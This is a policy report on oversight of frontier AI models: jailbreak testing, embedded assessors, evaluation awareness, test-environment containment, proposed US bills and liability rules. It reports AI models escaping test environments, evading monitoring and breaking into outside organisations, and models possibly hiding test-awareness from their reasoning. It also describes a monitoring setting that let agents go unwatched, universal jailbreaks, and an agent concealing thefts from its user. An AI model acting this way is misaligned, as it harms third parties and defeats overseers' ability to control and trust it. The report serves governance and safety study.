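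OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that safeguards obstruct the whole chain. Suppose an attack needs ten forbidden answers and a monitor blocks 80 percent of them, about the share that OpenAI's system caught in its cybersecurity tests. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But an attacker can retry, and a universal jailbreak may defeat the same monitor at every step. The attacker's real chance of success may therefore be close to the chance of finding one such jailbreak, which AISI did every time. OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason.

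An internal advisory group then made a recommendation, and the company decided that the safeguards were sufficient. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, then made them broadly available by July 9. Four private firms attacked the safeguards for more than a month starting June 3, so they were still testing when the first partners got access. The changes that OpenAI attributes to outside testers were to the policies and safeguards around the model. OpenAI also tightened its cybersecurity safeguards, so they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, along with some harmless requests.

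### Outside testers and embedded assessors

Most outside testers send prompts to a model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further, and white-box access covers the whole model. Deeper access can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but leaked information could help thieves and competitors.

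An embedded assessor works inside the company, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents, and so can see how staff use a model, which even white-box access to the model does not reveal. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of its system for monitoring AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system mislabel what internal agents were doing, so it was much less likely to monitor them. Someone sending prompts from outside would have had almost no chance of discovering this.

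The second embedded assessment was less successful. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by its models. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Working in a developer's offices is of limited use if the developer still decides what assessors may see. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

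Outside testing remains the better way to measure dangerous abilities, because several specialist groups can work off site at the same time. Embedded assessors are better placed to check monitoring, permissions and internal use. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

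Independence is a problem for both kinds of assessor. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It warns the public not to treat the test as formal oversight. Embedded assessors learn far more confidential information, so a similar contract would let a developer block more of their findings. They may also hope for a job at the company. US law bars some senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they supervised, and AI assessors could accept a similar rule.

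### Tests that are too short or too late

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside testers had one week to test each of two Claude models in 2025. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong, so they mostly find obvious problems.

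Giving testers more time delays the release and can also make their findings out of date. Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so after 20 business days the testers may know a lot about a version that the developer has already replaced. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring long tests of an early version and a short repeat on the final one.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let AISI test their new models. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

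Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm during internal deployment. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and the company says the model significantly sped up their work. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a new model ten tasks a day for 60 days, and it does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. The company should expect six such incidents before a release test starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. A law could likewise require a short test before staff get a model and a fuller one before customers do.

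### What a suspicious model's results are worth

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose a model with this level of suspicion goes through 1,000 scenarios without a failure. By the 3/n rule, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent. But if its behavior under suspicion can't be used to predict how it behaves otherwise, only the 40 unsuspecting runs count, and the bound rises to 7.5 percent. Testers would need 25,000 scenarios to collect 1,000 unsuspecting runs and restore the 0.3 percent bound.

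This is a worst-case reading. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. Anthropic has looked for signs of this inside its models. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, the company's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If that share applied here, 570 runs would count:

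| Runs that count | Number | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Those in which awareness affected no choice | 570 | 0.5% |
| Those in which the model suspected nothing | 40 | 7.5% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed those choices. Without knowing that, a regulator can't tell which row to use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe, because a model that thinks nothing in the test is real may be careless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence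 even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. If testers discarded such runs, a model could excuse any misconduct by calling it part of a test.

A lack of warning signs is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have suspected a test less often, or it may have left its suspicions out of its written reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved far less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehavior.

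One partial remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about tests when it used real conversations and coding sessions. For the coding sessions, it had to simulate the model's tools. To check the simulation, it asked an AI judge to pick the real session from a pair, and the judge picked the simulated one 42 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, past sessions show only what users have already asked for, and few include a chance to cause a catastrophe.

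### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

Tests can themselves cause harm. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated this break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and broken into the systems of three organizations. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta.

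AISI had its own incident in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the most serious run, the model attacked a real software project, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI models also acted against real people in AISI's tests.

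In an earlier warning sign, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems during a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The attempt set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage or leak.

AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Instructions to the model are not enough. When AISI replayed its July incident in a simulation, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Several of the other escapes began with a misconfigured environment, so testers should also try to escape the environment themselves before putting a model in it.

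Testers should also read the transcripts as they go. If each run had the same nine-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester who paused to read the first ten transcripts would have had a 90 percent chance of finding at least one bad run before starting the other 33.

Stricter containment makes some tests less informative. Tests without internet access can't reveal everything a model could do online, and an artificial network may worsen evaluation awareness by looking more like a test. Testers can build realistic copies of outside services, but they often don't have time.

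A law that requires these tests also requires people to run dangerous models with the safeguards off, often at several organizations at once. The law therefore needs a containment standard for the tests, and that standard should apply to government testers as well as companies.

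## Choosing who tests and who can stop a release

OpenAI ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, invited others to run more, and decided for itself that the results justified a release. A law could give the testing, the decision or both to someone else. The tester could be a government-licensed private verifier or a government body. The law could also require government approval for release, whoever did the testing.

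### Four arrangements

Developers know their own models best. They can start testing before anyone else has access and can pay for hundreds of thousands of hours of computing to search for weaknesses. They are also the least independent testers, because a developer that finds a serious danger may lose months of revenue.

An independent verification organization (IVO) has less to lose from a bad result than the developer does. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for licensing such bodies instead of only funding government testers, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access to models they can negotiate with developers. Guaranteed access and steady fees could attract more people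 to the field. But if developers choose which verifier to pay, verifiers have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

Government testers don't need to please customers, and they can use secret information about weapons. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can build a skilled team. The American equivalent, a division of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP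 sources* (2026). A body like this may be independent of AI companies but not of a president who wants a particular model released or blocked. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A government needs relatively few testers. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model occupies 24 testers for 20 business days. That is 14,400 days of work a year, or about 65 full-time testers. At $400,000 each, they would cost $26 million a year, very little compared with what the companies spend. But if all five developers submitted a model in the same month, the government would need 120 testers to avoid a queue.

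A queue matters most where release needs approval, because the model stays off the market until an official approves it. Officials also have a reason to be slow, since the public will blame them for approving a harmful model but few people will notice if a useful one arrives late.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests itself | Knows the model best | Weakest | Fastest | Large |
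| Licensed private verifier | High, but in a few small groups | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Fast if it already works inside the company | Small, but fees could expand it |
| Government body tests | Depends on hiring; can use secret information | Better protected from companies than from politicians | Depends on staffing | Small in the US |
| Release needs government approval | Depends on whose tests the government uses | As for a government tester | Slowest | Needs spare reviewers for busy months |

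None of these arrangements supplies the tests themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. If the evidence is inconclusive, a verifier can say so in its report, but an official who rules on releases must still approve or refuse the model.

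### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before anyone can sell it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

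The plane had new software, MCAS, that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the extension until after the first crash.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the plane describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees checking the plane on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not report it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

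The FAA could therefore refuse approval throughout, but it lacked the information to use that power well. Even good information was not always enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design, if left unfixed, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

An IVO would be a separate company, so its staff would not be judging their own employer's product. But it would still learn about many problems from the developer's employees, who need protection if they speak up. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for omitting the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. Employees could confidentially report incidents to the government under the bill, but nothing in it would stop their employer from firing them for it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act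 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* has a different complaint, that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations of its rules. (ARI stands for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Democrat Lori Trahan, later wrote a revised version. The July bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether the developers keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

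To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good incentive to report problems. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless could lose its license but would not owe them damages.

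The bill would bar developers from tying an ordinary compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result. It contains no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.

Once the system is running, an IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would start a series of deadlines:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
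| 14 | Deadline for the developer to tell the IVO how it has responded or will respond |
| 21 | Deadline for the IVO to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 30 | Deadline for the developer to send the government its own account, with the IVO's opinion, and to publish the report with redactions |

The government would therefore know the IVO's findings on the first day and have the developer's response by day 30. If new information undermined an earlier report, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplement, and the exchange would have to finish within 21 days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

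Developers release models more often than IVOs must regularly report on them. If an IVO had reported on OpenAI on March 31, 2026, its next regular report would have been due on September 30, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra between those dates. A supplement could cover a new model, but the bill does not require the IVO to finish assessing a model before customers or the developer's own staff start using it.

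The system would also take years to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once an IVO with room for a client was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the first such IVO got its license in March 2028, developers could wait until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until that September. If no IVO with room for a client ever got a license, developers would never have to hire one.

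*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions and providing no budget. The only fees the bill authorizes cover the cost of registering developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary*.

### The test of acceptable risk

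An IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. The law would thus allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. If a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $10 trillion, the model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 0.5 percent. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are $200 billion, the limit rises to 2 percent.

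This principle is defensible, and people use it to justify risky surgery. But a patient usually both takes the risk and gets the benefit, whereas a model's profits would go to its developer and a catastrophe could kill people who never used the model.

A model can also pass the test even if the developer could cheaply make it safer. If the probability in the example is 0.4 percent, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the probability would reduce the expected loss by $20 billion, but the developer could meet the standard without it. Because the test applies to each model separately, the risks can add up. Ten models, each with an independent 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, have a 3.9 percent chance of causing at least one.

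Critics object most to developers being the first to test their own models. A developer would write its own safety framework, choose the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, assess its model against them and decide whether to release it. The government would set minimum requirements for the framework but no limit on how dangerous a model may be. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included ARI (2026) insisted that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding safety standards.

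Developers have the most information, so it is reasonable for them to make the first judgment. Their going first would matter less if someone else had to agree before release. Under the July bill, the IVO may disagree months later, after some of the anticipated benefits and risks have become real.

### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order would also cover modified versions and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

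The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too immediate. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The deadlines leave little time to move from a provisional order to a final one. A developer could ask for a hearing on day 10, and the Secretary would have until day 40 to rule. The Secretary could issue a final order only after ruling and only while the provisional order was still in force, so a ruling on day 40 would leave five days to issue it. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the bill would forbid another provisional order on the same facts.

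A company that violates an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop, but the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for willful violations probably would.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans and informal pressure, but if the procedure were badly drafted, officials would have no alternative in an emergency.

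### When the tester can't block release

Suppose a developer releases a model on the day an IVO starts testing it. The IVO takes 28 days to find that the model can help novices make a biological weapon, and three more to refer the matter. The Secretary issues an order the next day, when customers have already had the model for 32 days. If the developer also published the weights, an order could not recover the copies.

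A model with less urgent risks could remain on the market indefinitely. An IVO might conclude that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, but that no catastrophe is close. The developer would have to respond in writing and could be fined if it didn't, but the bill itself doesn't require it to follow the IVO's recommendations, though regulations might. The Secretary might also try to treat the risk as imminent, since an imminent catastrophic risk is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and a risk can be present even when the harm is years away. But a court might reject that reading, because it would make almost every catastrophic risk imminent.

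A fixed testing period before release is not enough if the developer can go ahead when the period ends. Under US law from 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the evidence was inadequate. She kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time, and the drug was still off the market when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law, and a new drug now cannot be sold until the FDA approves it.

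The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 has a similar weakness. It asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A test of 20 business days takes 28 of those 30, leaving two days for testers to write up the results and officials to read them. A developer that disliked the conclusion could still release the model.

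As a compromise, a tester's objection could delay a release while an official decides whether to stop it. If testers objected to three of 30 releases and each objection caused a 30-day delay, the average delay would be three days per release. The other 27 models would go out on schedule, and the official would have time to stop any of the three that worried the testers.

### Rival proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI bills that were competing in Congress in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

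Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the revised one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his coauthors think this requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Their view suggests that the administration's voluntary review is less voluntary in practice than on paper.

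The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The November outline of the bill emphasized emergency authority and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors published a draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

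The draft would also let the government's testing center limit how fast a company's models improve. A very low limit would amount to a development moratorium imposed by an agency. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine in that time. The bill would also depend heavily on a testing center that is now very small and close to the White House.

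Anthropic's proposal, which Politico published in October, is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger, whereas the July FRONTIER Act counts the 72 hours from when the IVO identifies the danger. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic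 has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

Senators have made less progress. Their September draft would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

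| Law or proposal | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed IVOs | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | IVOs | Federal government | Proposed without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Federal government; release needs approval | Introduced in the Senate |
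| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Federal government, after convincing a court | Under revision |
| June 2026 executive order | Government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under a voluntary review | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors, once a year | No approval needed for release | Audits start in 2028 |
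| EU AI Act | Provider; Commission can run its own evaluation | European Commission, usually after release | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 |

All the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This is a much weaker requirement than getting an auditor's approval.

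The European Commission already has stronger powers than any US regulator. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused to cooperate with its IVO would be fined $1 million a day, so it would take about 20 months to owe as much. But European providers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so Europe has the same gap between release and enforcement.

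### Constitutional limits on licensing a model

Courts have not settled whether the US government may require a license to release an AI model. The main objection is that the First Amendment makes it very hard for officials to forbid speech in advance. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged rules that required a license to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected expression, but the court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because people can't read them to learn an idea. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

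If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, the procedure for blocking a release would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly go to court and bear the burden of proof. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge the law's constitutionality at any time. But it could not get ordinary court review of a provisional order, which might last 45 days, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Those terms would probably fail the *Freedman* test. Anthropic's draft, which critics call too weak, would come closer to meeting it because the government would have to go to court.

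The government's position is much stronger if courts treat a model as a product. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, without a hearing, partly because mine owners could get a prompt decision afterward, within five days. Under the July bill, a developer could wait 30 days for a decision after asking for one.

Giving a private verifier the power to block a release also creates a problem, because the Supreme Court has long been wary of letting private companies regulate others. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy, partly because the company remained under a federal agency's control. This favors the July bill's approach, in which the IVO investigates and the Secretary decides. Congress could still let an IVO's objection trigger a short delay, as long as an official could end it.

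## Choosing the liability rule

A model can pass every required test, go on sale with official approval and still hurt people. Negligence, product defect and strict liability rules differ in who bears the loss, and the rule a legislator chooses also affects which precautions developers take and which models they release.

### One release under three rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in harm, for an expected harm of $5 million. A better monitoring system would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 0.4 percent, which would reduce the expected harm by $3 million.

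One well-known test of negligence, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent and owes damages if the harm occurs. A developer that installs it owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

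Under strict liability, the developer owes damages with or without the monitoring. It still has a reason to install it, because that lowers its total expected cost from $5 million to $4 million. Both rules therefore lead to the same precaution, but they can lead to different decisions about the release itself. Suppose the release earns $1.5 million after the developer has paid for the monitoring:

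| With the monitoring installed | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected damages | $0 | $2 million |
| Victims' expected uncompensated loss | $2 million | $0 |
| Developer's expected result | Profit of $1.5 million | Loss of $0.5 million |

Only strict liability stops this release, which would cause $0.5 million more in harm than it earns the developer. That is the right result if the developer's earnings reflect all the good the model does. But if users would gain another $1 million beyond what they pay, the release would do more good than harm, and strict liability would wrongly stop it.

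Under a product-defect rule, the claimant must show that the product was unsafe, not that its maker was careless. In many US states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The version with monitoring is such an alternative, so the version without it is defective. Once the monitoring is in place, the claimant must identify a further improvement that the developer should have made. If there is none, the victims bear the $2 million, as under negligence.

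European law instead defines a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might decide that people are entitled to expect a model not to cause a $500 million disaster, however well it was monitored. This rule would then work much like strict liability.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under all three rules, a claimant has to prove harm and trace it to the defendant or its product. This can be difficult when AI is involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that the criminal used AI.

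The break-ins of July 2026 show that companies can have the same problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Anthropic found the intrusions when reviewing its own test transcripts. Hugging Face did notice about 17,000 actions on its systems in under two days, but OpenAI took several more days to confirm publicly that its models were responsible. A law that requires developers to report incidents therefore also makes it easier for victims to sue.

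Fault is even harder to prove. A model's behavior depends on billions of weights, so a plaintiff usually can't show a jury a faulty line of code. The best evidence of carelessness is probably in test results and internal messages, which the developer holds.

Victims who prove that a developer was careless may still lose, because civil courts generally also require them to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If the developer in the example leaves out the monitoring and the harm occurs, there is a 60 percent chance that the monitoring would have prevented it, so the victims win. But suppose a different safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. Leaving it out is careless, because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. Yet the victims would lose, because there is only a 40 percent chance that it would have prevented the disaster.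 Unless courts relax the standard, developers can leave out such safeguards without having to compensate the victims.

Difficulties of proof can also reverse the ranking of the rules. If victims can trace the harm to the model only half the time, a developer under strict liability expects to pay $2.5 million without the monitoring and $1 million with it. The monitoring saves the developer $1.5 million but costs $2 million, so the developer releases the model without it. Under negligence, installing the monitoring removes the whole $2.5 million of expected liability, so the developer installs it.

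But this comparison assumes that victims can easily prove fault. If they can prove it in only 70 percent of the cases they trace, they win 35 percent of all cases. Expected damages without the monitoring then fall to $1.75 million, so the developer leaves it out under negligence too. The rules of evidence can therefore matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

A negligence rule can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company might avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks because the records could help a claimant. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, instead advise clients to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards in a test, since a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A legislature could resolve this conflict by requiring companies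 to keep such records.

### Developer, deployer, user and criminal

Several parties may have contributed to the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which a developer might be liable under existing US law. In one, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from their test environment and spreads around the world. Responsibility is clearest in this case because no customer was involved.

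In another case, a user asks a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) discusses a similar agent, which steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides this from its user. Even a careful user would not have prevented or discovered the thefts. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have stopped the agent. This may be impossible, and everyone involved could then escape liability.

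A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would close this gap. The developer would have to pay if the victim showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort (a wrong for which people can sue) if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill would let a court presume that the AI system had whatever mental state the court would infer in a human who acted the same way.

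SB 358 would do less for victims of deliberate crime, the third case. A criminal who uses a model to write a worm intends the harm, so the bill would not make the developer pay. The victims could sue the criminal, who probably can't pay, or try to prove that the developer was negligent. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's crime was an unforeseeable "intervening cause". That argument would be awkward for AI companies to make, since their safety reports describe how criminals might misuse their models. However, some US courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could also differ about AI.

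When two companies are liable for the same loss, victims can recover less if each company owes only its share than if each owes the whole loss. Suppose a court finds a developer 70 percent responsible for a $10 million loss and a deployer 30 percent responsible, but the deployer has only $1 million. If each owes only its share, the victims collect $8 million. Under joint and several liability, each owes the whole loss, so the victims can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the deployer. This rule protects victims well, but a developer may have to pay for a customer's mistakes.

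### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to update their own laws. A chatbot already on sale before then remains under the old directive, which does not mention software. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble says that developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* points out. A company that sells someone else's product under its own brand is also treated as a manufacturer.

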